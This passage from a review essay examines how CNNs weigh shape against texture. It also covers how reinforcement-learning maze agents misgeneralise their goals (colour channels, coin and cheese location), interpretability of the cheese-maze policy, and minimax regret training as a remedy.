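All 12 networks lost the most accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape, and so did people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. One version of ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy as the other on the 6 × 6 grid, though the two differ only in training. ResNet-50s trained from scratch on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. The order in which a single architecture relies on these cues therefore varies across these fields.

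The comparison between shape and texture is less secure because the two manipulations were not equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' own checks, the 6 × 6 shuffle cut two measures of shape to an average of 18% of their original value, while the smoothing filter cut two measures of texture only to about 52%. A network that relied equally on both cues could lose more accuracy under the shuffle for that reason alone.

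Shuffling also leaves visible seams between the pieces. As a control, the researchers drew the seams onto unshuffled images. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and full shuffling cut it to 7%. Shuffling does further damage, but some of the apparent reliance on shape could be a reaction to the artificial lines. The seams also interrupt some real contours, so the control can't completely separate the effect of the lines from the effect of disrupted shape.

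### Matching the amount of damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two manipulations on one scale. Measures of edges and surfaces can't provide that scale. For example, shifting an image by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores but leaves the object just as recognisable.

They instead measure how well the categories can still be told apart. Each image becomes a list of numbers computed by a fixed recipe that involves no trained neural network. Let J be the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by a manipulation is then

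SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_clean,

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the index is 0.25. The researchers varied the strength of a blur, which suppresses texture, and of a smooth warping of the image, which disrupts shape. They then compared accuracy where the two had similar SDI values.

All five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but the reason for the difference isn't certain, because Jiang and colleagues changed the manipulation as well as matching its strength. Unlike shuffling, warping leaves no seams, and it may preserve local shape that shuffling destroys. The separability index also depends on the method chosen to compute it, and a network could use differences between categories that this method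 misses. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but all of them summarise how far apart the categories lie.

### Testing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which no image contains a conflict. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images show an object's contours in white on black, and the texture images show rearranged patches cut from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, a much smaller gap than on the older images.

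The score uses the position r of the correct label in the network's full ranking of labels:

sensitivity = average of 1/r over all images.

A correct label scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Shape and texture each have their own sensitivity, which measures how well the network recognises that cue. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Like the older score, this ratio doesn't show how large either sensitivity is, so Kim and colleagues interpret it alongside both.

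The ranking of networks changes considerably. The table compares five ResNet-50s, and its last column gives preferences calculated from the sensitivities that Kim and colleagues report. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to fool the network, and mixed augmentation uses blended or partly masked images.

| Training | Shape bias, conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, new images |
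|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, large alterations | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Standard ImageNet | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| Mixed augmentation, one recipe | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 56% |

The adversarially trained network drops from first place to last. It recognises both cues worse than the standard network does, much like network C after further training. The network with mixed augmentation has the lowest shape bias on the conflict images but recognises shapes best of all five.

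Whether a bias appears to persist also depends on the test. The third network in the table trained on ordinary and stylised images together, then on ordinary images alone. After the second stage, it had lost nearly all of its extra shape bias when tested on the conflict images, but it kept about 70% of its gain in shape sensitivity over the standard network when tested on the new images. Each row describes one trained network, so these comparisons don't show how much the results would vary between seeds.

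The relation between shape preference and accuracy also changes with the test images. ResNet-50s that showed a stronger texture preference on the conflict images tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. But when Kim and colleagues held the training method fixed and varied the architecture, the more accurate networks preferred shape. On the new images, shape preference correlated with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

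The evidence that the new ranking is correct is weaker. Kim and colleagues validate their test partly by checking that its results match expectations, such as that adversarial training should not alter the balance between shape and texture. If adversarial training does make networks follow shape in a conflict, the older test detected a real effect that the new one failed to detect. The results also depend on the choice of categories. With less distinctive categories, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant, but the effect of adversarial training was.

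A deeper limitation is that REFINED-BIAS measures the balance between two abilities, and a network with balanced abilities may still strongly prefer one cue. A network that recognises every outline and every texture perfectly gets a shape preference score of 50% under the new formula, whichever cue it would follow when the two conflict.

### What remains of the texture claim

It is still true that, on the original images, CNNs trained on ImageNet usually chose the texture's category when they chose either, while people usually chose the shape's. Crowded backgrounds and the leakage of shape into texture also cannot by themselves explain the effect of training on Stylized-ImageNet. Both ResNet-50s saw the same conflict images, yet the one trained on ImageNet scored 22% for shape and the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 81%. The size of that gap could still depend on the images.

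Defenders can also point to a control experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still favoured shape, and the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet still chose shape more often than the standard one. But the standard networks showed less texture bias, as one would expect if the textured backgrounds had inflated it. In another control, people told to ignore shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. This control is a weaker defence because participants used the same icons and may have struggled to recognise the same textures.

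The dispute is partly about terminology. Burgert and colleagues reject an inherent texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that local textures matter more than global shape, and the suppression results for the basic ResNet-50 fit this claim, since the model lost slightly more accuracy from smoothing than from the 3 × 3 shuffle. Its large loss came from disrupting contours within small regions. Burgert and colleagues classify these contours as local shape, whereas Geirhos and colleagues classified many bottles crowded together, including their contours, as texture.

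The conflict images cannot support the broader claim that CNNs rely mainly on texture to recognise ordinary photographs, and the two suppression studies reach different conclusions about that claim. We also cannot treat the difference between 95.9% and 22.1% as the size of a real gap between people and networks, because people could identify the texture in fewer than half of the images.

### What a conflict test needs

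A conflict test should use cues that are equally easy to see, and the experimenter can check this by presenting each cue alone. An agent that walks to a bright gem instead of a faint line may not have detected the line, and object visibility matters in the maze experiments.

A report of an agent's preference should include its success rate on each cue alone and the number of trials in which it chose neither. Suppose two agents each choose the gem over the line in 90% of trials. If the first finds either object 95% of the time when it appears alone, its choices reflect a preference. If the second finds a lone gem 95% of the time but a lone line only 20% of the time, its choices may reflect an inability to find lines.

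That inability could itself result from training, since a network that learns colour first may never learn to use shape. The experimenter can check by training a second agent of the same design on shape alone, as Wolnitza and Dellen did with the symbols their network had ignored.

Experimenters should use both tests that remove a cue and tests that put two cues in conflict, because each can miss what the other finds. If either of two cues is enough for a task, removing one may not affect performance, and only a conflict will reveal which the agent prefers. But a conflict can't show whether the agent would still reach its goal without the losing cue. Comparing the effects of removing different cues also requires matching how much usable information each removal destroys, and the disagreement over texture suggests there is no settled way to do this.

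## Colour against shape in maze agents

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier version of the yellow line experiment with different objects. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random in each maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it always went to the star, which matched the training goal in colour. In the 2022 version by Langosco and colleagues, the agent trained on the yellow line also favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 tests.

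The objects appeared at random spots, so location couldn't serve as a cue, unlike in the same team's experiments with a coin and a piece of cheese. Koch and colleagues attributed such outcomes mostly to inductive bias, which here seemed to favour colour.

That explanation leaves open what the bias is and where it comes from. It could lie in the convolutional network, the PPO training algorithm or the way the game encodes its images. The two versions do rule out an effect specific to one training shape, since the agents chose colour over shape with both the gem and the line. But in both versions the goal was yellow and the object that shared its shape was red.

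### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first reran the original code and found that the agent often could not see the objects. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a picture 25 maze squares across, each square ends up two or three pixels wide. In 100 randomly chosen mazes, the shrinking erased the line in about 50% and the gem in about 20%. Objects that survived were one to four coloured pixels, which leaves very little shape for a network to use.

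Two smaller flaws were that the gem's yellow differed slightly from the line's, and that the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

A rough calculation can estimate the effect of the missing objects. If the line and the gem disappear independently, the agent sees both in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference, which goes to the visible object when it sees only one and is otherwise equally likely to reach either, would reach the gem first in 65% of mazes. An agent that goes to the gem whenever it is visible, and is otherwise equally likely to reach either object, would reach the gem first in 90%. The reported 89% is close to the second figure, so poor visibility inflated the preference for the gem but probably didn't create it.

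Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak for this reason. They also suspect that the agent had learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, for mazes in which it couldn't see the goal. Some of their own agents seemed to have learned such a routine. In mazes where both objects were invisible, these agents still reached one of them in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement.

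### A smaller maze and 100 seeds

To avoid these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares, so every object was large enough to keep its shape. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours. They also removed dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and ended each test episode when the agent reached either object.

The smaller maze also cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to about 40 minutes. At the original rate, training the study's more than 1,000 agents would have taken over 40,000 GPU hours.

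Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, for 10 million steps each, changing only the random seed between agents. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first in each maze.

An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. They therefore treat a score of 80% as a full preference.

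This compresses the scale. If an agent pursues the gem in a share q of mazes and the line in the rest, and reaches the object it is pursuing first 80% of the time, its recorded score for the gem is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

A recorded score of 65% therefore corresponds to the agent pursuing the gem in 75% of mazes. A score well above 80% would suggest that the agent steers around the other object.

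### The preference changes with the colour of the line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek replicated the original result with the red line and the yellow gem. Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and still navigated well, although several had no preference. The researchers then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most still navigated well. With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem again, but some navigated much worse.

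Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the difference by the colour channels. Because yellow is red plus green, an agent can find a yellow line on a black background through red alone, through green alone or through both, and it earns the same reward each way. The test objects then look different to different agents:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem | Red line and green line |
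|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible | Only the green line is visible |
| Red | Both are visible | Only the gem is visible | Only the red line is visible |
| Both | Both are visible, the gem in two channels | Both are visible, the gem in two channels | Both are visible, in one channel each |

A green line looks identical to the training goal for an agent that relies on green. If the agent goes to the line instead of the gem, the experimenter records a preference for shape, although the same agent seemed to prefer colour when the line was red. An agent that relies on red gives the opposite results.

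The table also shows that the test favoured the gem. Any channel that contains the red or green line also contains the yellow gem, so differences in visibility can make an agent prefer the gem or leave it indifferent, but they can't make it prefer the line. An agent that chooses the green line must be using something else, most likely shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralisation here happens mostly through colour. That fits the differences between agents, but their explanation also depends on agents recognising a line within the channel they use.

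The original mazes had textured backgrounds, so a yellow line could also show up in the blue channel, as a dark gap in a texture that contained blue. The textures could also make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this explained why the agents reacted so differently to the red and green lines. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. The difference also disappeared on grey backgrounds, where every line is visible in all three channels, although more agents lost skill there.

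### How much the channels explain

The most direct test of the explanation gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background. Both objects are lines, so shape can't influence the choice. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. However, agents that preferred the red line lost some skill in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent may be responsible.

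They then checked whether an agent's choice between the green line and the red line predicted its original choice between the yellow gem and the red line. On the channel account, agents that prefer the green line rely on green, so they should also prefer the yellow gem. A linear regression across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75). The test in which shape did not vary therefore predicted more than half of the variation between agents in the test of colour against shape.

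The other 44% is harder to explain. Each score comes from 1,000 mazes, so its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain the remainder unless the agents hardly differed. Fitting a straight line may account for part of the remainder. An agent that uses both channels might prefer the gem almost as strongly as one that uses only green, because the gem stands out in both channels and the red line stands out in only one. The relation would then level off, and a straight line would fit it imperfectly even if the channel account were entirely correct.

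Some agents contradict this account. Agent-8894, named after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on green should have chosen the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent learned both cues, with a stronger preference for lines than for green. If so, the same training procedure can produce an agent for which shape outranks colour, though this seems rare.

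The layout of the maze may also matter. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment where some goals were ambiguous. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The researchers propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. An agent that picks the gem in 65% of mazes might then be following a fixed rule that depends on, say, where the walls are, and an average over 1,000 mazes can't reveal such a rule.

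### Agents trained on a red line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. Because the agents had no choice of channel, the researchers expected no goal misgeneralisation. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and the rest pursued the gem. In the red channel, the yellow line looks exactly like the training goal, so agents that used only this channel and recognised lines should have chosen it. The split surprised Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who say they cannot explain it.

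The agents may have reacted to the green in the yellow line. No goal in training contained any green, so the reward didn't determine how the network should respond to a green object. Another test gives this explanation some support, because some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80% of mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek interpret this as avoidance and suggest that the agents may have perceived the other lines as walls. Agents that avoid green might also avoid the yellow line and end up at the red gem. If this is right, the agents that steer away from green lines should be the same ones that chose the red gem. Both tests used the same 100 agents, so the existing data could show whether they are.

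Agent-1983, from the same group, responded to a new colour in the opposite way. It slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem. When given a choice between a blue line and a green line, it skilfully pursued the blue one, even though its training had never rewarded it for reaching anything blue.

### One agent in 512

Scatter plots showed that several of the first few hundred agents behaved unlike the rest, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a larger experiment to look for more. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White has the maximum value in all three colour channels, which gives the agents more ways to find the goal. They then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair.

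Some of the unusual agents fit the channel account well. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as one would expect if they ignored the blue channel, the only one in which the two lines differ. Agent-410 and Agent-1278 very strongly preferred blue lines, and Agent-1278 navigated badly when the choice was between red and green. Agent-2505 and Agent-9986 had no colour preference. Agent-2505 navigated well in every test, but Agent-9986 became much less capable when the objects were visible in only one channel.

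Other agents are harder to interpret. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were in single-channel colours, yet it strongly favoured purple lines. Agent-9510 had trouble when a maze contained two white lines. Each of its training mazes had contained only one, so a maze with two copies of the goal was new to it.

When offered a white gem and a yellow line, only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439, strongly preferred the gem and remained highly capable. The gem matched the training goal in colour, and the line matched it in shape. In the original test, by contrast, most agents had strongly preferred the colour match.

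The number of shared colour channels may explain the reversal. A yellow line keeps two of a white line's three channels, while a red line keeps one of a yellow line's two. In the white-line experiment, an agent would have to rely mainly on blue to miss the yellow line. The comparison isn't exact, because only the original test used textured backgrounds. Still, colour beat shape in just one of the two experiments, although the network, the training algorithm and the two shapes were the same in both.

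When an event occurs once in 512 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. If the true rate is 1 in 512, an experiment with 100 seeds would miss such an agent 82% of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found these agents by searching a table of 512 × 22 measurements with sorting, clustering and outlier detection. A search of that size will turn up some extreme values. They dismiss one agent's seemingly circular colour preferences as almost surely a statistical artefact, because the preferences were all between 45% and 50%. A strong preference over 1,000 mazes can't be sampling noise in the same way, but it remains unclear whether Agent-439 had learned a distinct goal or was at the far end of a continuous range.

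### No colour bias, or a bias in the channels

These results have two possible explanations. The agents may have no colour bias, in which case the original finding is an artefact of pairing yellow with red. Or the bias may be real but apply to individual colour channels rather than to colours as people see them.

Giving the line a new colour changed the preferences of many agents without any retraining, which is evidence that those preferences were an artefact rather than a stable bias. Also, if the agents that seemed to choose the gem for its colour could not see the red line, they may not have been choosing between the two objects at all.

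Chance alone can't explain the pattern, because most agents preferred the gem to the red line, and whether an agent favoured red or green lines predicted much of the remaining variation. Many agents also seem to have relied mainly on one channel when two would have served equally well, which resembles gradient starvation in classifiers.

The evidence therefore better supports the channel reading. Agents from many seeds tend to rely on particular colour channels, but whether an agent relies on red or green depends largely on chance. A developer who knew the training procedure could predict that the next agent would probably go to the yellow gem rather than the red line, but not which of two single-coloured lines it would prefer.

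Ramanauskas and Şimşek are cautious about how far this extends. They acknowledge that their simplified mazes may lack the diversity an agent needs to learn any meaningful generalisation, and they expect more complex agents with visual input to show a real preference between colour and shape. They also point out that objects in real images rarely have pure colours, with a value of zero in one or two channels. A red bus in a photograph has some green and blue, so an agent that relied on the green channel could still see it.

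Another reason for caution is that each training maze contained only one object, so an agent could earn full reward by going to anything that was not wall, floor or mouse. It never had to tell a yellow line from another object, and it may have learned neither "yellow" nor "line" in any useful sense. Adding an unrewarded blue gem to every training maze would force the agent to make that distinction. The gem is neither yellow nor a line, so the agent would have to use at least one of those cues, but the reward would still not favour one over the other.

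Experimenters could also change the colours or the encoding. When Brown and Young found that shape outweighed colour, their red, green and blue objects each used a separate channel, so they did not overlap as yellow and red do. A more direct test would keep the yellow line, the gem and the maze but recode the images to give yellow its own channel. If the agents' preferences come from the channels, red and green lines should then lose their special relation to the yellow gem. If they have a more general preference for colour, they should still choose the gem, whatever the line's colour.

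## Location against object, and how much contrary data changes the goal

Location also becomes a cue when the rewarded object is always in the same place, which was not the case in the yellow line mazes. Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents follow the location or the object in two games, one with a coin and one with cheese. They also varied how often training separated the two cues, which lets us examine how much contrary evidence it takes to change an agent's goal.

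### A coin at the end of the level

The coin experiment used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed at a random accessible spot after training, the agent generally ran past it.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. To estimate this rate, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level. The coin therefore seems to have influenced the agent somewhat, though much less than location did.

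To test whether the agent was moving right or heading for the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and went through it every time, still moving right. PPO, the training algorithm, also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part of the agent that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and showed no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible.

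Two parts of one system, trained together on the same levels, had thus learned different cues. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts have different inductive biases, but the difference in cues may also come from their tasks. Moving right is the correct action almost everywhere in training, so the part that chooses actions has little need to recognise the wall. The critic must estimate how near the reward is, and the wall is a good sign of that.

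### Measuring the strength of a bias

When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, even a very weak bias can determine which one the agent learns, so such an experiment shows the direction of the bias but not its strength. To measure strength, researchers can add training levels where the two goals earn different rewards and see how many it takes to change which goal the agent learns.

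Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a growing share of the training levels. At 2%, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. They counted deaths and stuck agents separately so that a loss of skill would not be mistaken for a change of goal. By this measure, the bias towards moving right was fairly weak. It may have been weaker still, because they tried no share between zero and 2%.

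The bias in the cheese experiment looks much stronger. An agent that had always found the cheese in the top-right corner of the maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region around the corner, and varied the region's side from 1 to 16 maze squares. Agents trained on larger regions found the cheese more often in fully random mazes, but they still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

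Even when the cheese is limited to a small region, it is away from the corner in most mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a later analysis of one of these agents, notes that the maze generator always leaves certain squares open. A 5 × 5 region contains at least nine of them, so the cheese is in the corner square in at most one training maze in nine. The cheese and the corner are therefore separate in at least 89% of training mazes, compared with the 2% that was enough in CoinRun.

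These shares are not comparable, however, because pursuing the wrong goal loses less reward in the cheese mazes. An agent that goes to the corner first can still reach the cheese and get its reward later. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a detour of ten steps (an assumed figure) reduces the reward by about 1%. If that happens in 89% of mazes, the average loss is about 0.9%. In CoinRun, missing the coin in 2% of levels loses up to 2% of the reward. Training could therefore have discouraged the wrong goal less in the cheese mazes, even though they separated the goals more than 40 times as often. A fair measure of a bias's strength has to include both the share of levels that separate the goals and the reward lost in each.

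### An agent that reliably pursues neither goal

Langosco and colleagues trained one agent for each region size from 1 to 15. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the agent trained with the 5 × 5 region. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the corner usually start together and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

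The agent ran in 10,000 random mazes, of which 5,239 had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. It reached the cheese in about 71% of those 5,239. In others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither.

If one cue simply outranked the other, the agent would make the same choice in every maze. If the choice were random, the layout of the maze would not predict it. Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances:

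- the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when these three distances were shorter. Predictions based on all three were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That removes more than a third of the errors, so the agent's choice depends partly on the layout. The remaining errors could come from chance or from unmeasured properties of the maze.

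The evidence is not equally strong for all three distances. Peli and Alex, two members of the team, examined them in a separate statistical analysis and also edited mazes by hand. Lengthening the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese. They are also confident that the distance between the cheese and the corner matters. They are less sure about the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which is highly correlated with the number of steps (0.886). Leaving it out did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The paper treats this distance as an established influence and concludes that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the pursuit of it, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

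Straight-line distances are important because a simple account of the agent's goals doesn't predict that they affect its behavior. If the agent assigned one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discounted both for delay, only the number of steps to each would matter. Cheese just behind a wall is close in a straight line but may be many steps away. Peli and Alex think the evidence rules out this account, but they allow that a more complex one might work. For example, the agent might gain a little value every turn from being near the corner and a fixed amount from the cheese, without having learned that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

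Mini and colleagues report mostly consistent statistics across more than a dozen of the agents, each of which had a different training region. This comparison suggests that this kind of training regularly produces dependence on distance. It does not show how much the 5 × 5 agent's balance between cheese and corner would change with a new seed.

### Cheese and corner inside the network

Mini and colleagues also examined how the network represents the cheese. About halfway through, the network has turned the image into 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. By inspecting these channels, the researchers found 11 in which high values mark the cheese's position.

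To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from a different maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too, since the swap sometimes changed the action even when the cheese was in the same place.

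The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 values at this stage of the network to +5.5. The agent then often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for spots far from the route to the corner, where the agent also often ignored real cheese. In mazes without cheese, the researchers scored each edit by the average per-step probability that the agent would take the direct path to the target. The score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

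Another experiment suggests that cheese and corner influence the agent partly independently. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese. With a similar method, they made it more likely to head for the corner, and they could produce both effects at once. But adding the cheese pattern did not make the agent more likely to head for the cheese, and subtracting the corner pattern did not make it less likely to head for the corner, though both effects would be expected if the agent simply had two adjustable drives.

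Near the network's output, the two goals are harder to separate. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines decision squares where channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, was highly active. High values in this channel push the agent upwards. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region, the agent went up and the cheese lay that way 99.5% of the time. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up 95% of the time, but the cheese lay that way in only 39%. In the others, up led to the corner.

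Switching the channel off raised the agent's success from 40% to 52% in smaller mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up is rarely useful. So the channel pointed to the cheese in the training mazes, but often to the corner in other mazes. The two sets of mazes are not exactly comparable, because decision squares in the training mazes tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner.

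### Are inductive biases only tie-breakers?

These findings bear on a dispute about what training does. On one common view, training selects the policies that earn the most reward, and inductive biases then break any ties. This fits the original cheese experiment, where going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward.

Critics reply that the tie-breaker picture already fails for the 5 × 5 agent. The cheese is usually a few squares from the corner, so going to the corner does not earn full reward, and a bias that only breaks ties should not have selected it. The agent should have learned to go to the cheese everywhere, but it didn't. The critics instead describe the agent as a collection of tendencies, each stronger in situations like those where it led to reward. This is the central idea of shard theory, which Peli and Alex lean towards, although they call their version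 of the hypothesis underdeveloped.

This argument has a gap, because the agent's failures occurred in test mazes. In training, an agent that headed for the corner but turned towards the cheese once it was close would earn nearly as much reward as one that always sought the cheese. The 99.5% figure for channel 121 suggests that the agent behaved well in training mazes, though it comes from selected squares. The 5 × 5 agent is therefore evidence against the assumption that "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" were the only candidates. It is weaker evidence that training produced a policy with clearly lower reward.

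Cases where the wrong goal earns clearly less reward provide better evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was in one corner in all but 1% of cases. Always going to the corner earned less than going to the cheese, yet ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner. So in a finite training run, a bias can outweigh a small difference in reward. Those who think biases only break ties could reply that with enough further training the agents would learn to go to the cheese, but real agents may not reach that limit.

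The strict version of this view also probably has few supporters. An agent that had memorised the best route through every training maze would earn at least as much reward as any other, but hardly anyone expects training to produce such an agent.

A reader of Peli and Alex's analysis raised a different objection, that the maze network is too weak to reveal how more capable agents make decisions. This reader predicted that as agents improve, "it seeks the cheese" will describe them more simply and more accurately than a collection of tendencies does. Statistics from one small network cannot settle whether this prediction is right.

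### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare mazes count for little, even if the agent does very badly in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an objective that does not depend on how common each maze is. A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible expected reward there minus the policy's own. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst mix of mazes:

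minimise over π the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where π is a policy, Λ is a mix of mazes and G is the average regret.

They prove that if a policy comes within ε of this minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible in any mix of mazes, including the one it meets after training. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every one. A policy within ε of zero therefore loses at most ε on average in any mix. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so it fails this standard no matter how rarely such mazes occur in ordinary training.

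The guarantee assumes that developers can train in mazes that separate the two goals once they have identified them, and that the reward there is correct. For the yellow line, they would have to build mazes with a yellow gem and a red line and decide which one to reward. Minimax regret can identify situations where the two goals differ, but not which goal the designers meant. The guarantee also weakens when the agent sees only part of its situation.

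The objective has to use regret because low reward can mean only that a maze is impossible. When the researchers trained agents on the mazes where they earned the least reward, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the selected mazes in most runs, and the agents learned almost nothing.

### How rare can separating mazes be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games on a 13 × 13 grid. The input has a separate layer for each type of object, with a 1 where the object is and a 0 elsewhere, so two types never share a layer the way yellow and red share the red channel of an ordinary image. In the game with keys and chests, opening a chest uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the separating mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

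The researchers varied the share of separating mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested every agent on separating mazes. The table shows the approximate share at which ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mix, began to produce agents with the rewarded goal.

| Game | Rewarded goal | Competing goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
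| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods train agents on a stored set of mazes where their estimated regret is high. One of these methods, ACCEL, also creates new mazes by making small changes to the stored ones. In the corner game, every regret-based method produced cheese-seeking agents at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest version of ACCEL kept agents from adopting the competing goal in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

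That version relied on a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible reward in each maze, which developers would rarely have. Without it, the method has to estimate that reward from the best score an agent has achieved in the maze so far. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high score in the separating mazes by chance, so the method underestimated the regret in those mazes, and ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. When the share of separating mazes was zero, ACCEL had none to multiply and succeeded only if its changes could turn an ordinary maze into a separating one.

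The change from one goal to the other also seems to be gradual within a single agent. In the corner game, the researchers tested one agent from each training condition with the cheese in 122 positions in the same maze. Agents trained with a larger share of separating mazes or a stronger method generally reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some had blind spots where they still failed. An agent near the threshold may therefore pursue the cheese in some places and not in others, like the 5 × 5 agent. These results cover only one seed per condition, so they can't show how much the blind spots vary between runs.

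The thresholds in the table depend on training length as well as the bias. In the dish game, longer ordinary training gradually led to the rewarded goal even at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, further training brought diminishing returns, and 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

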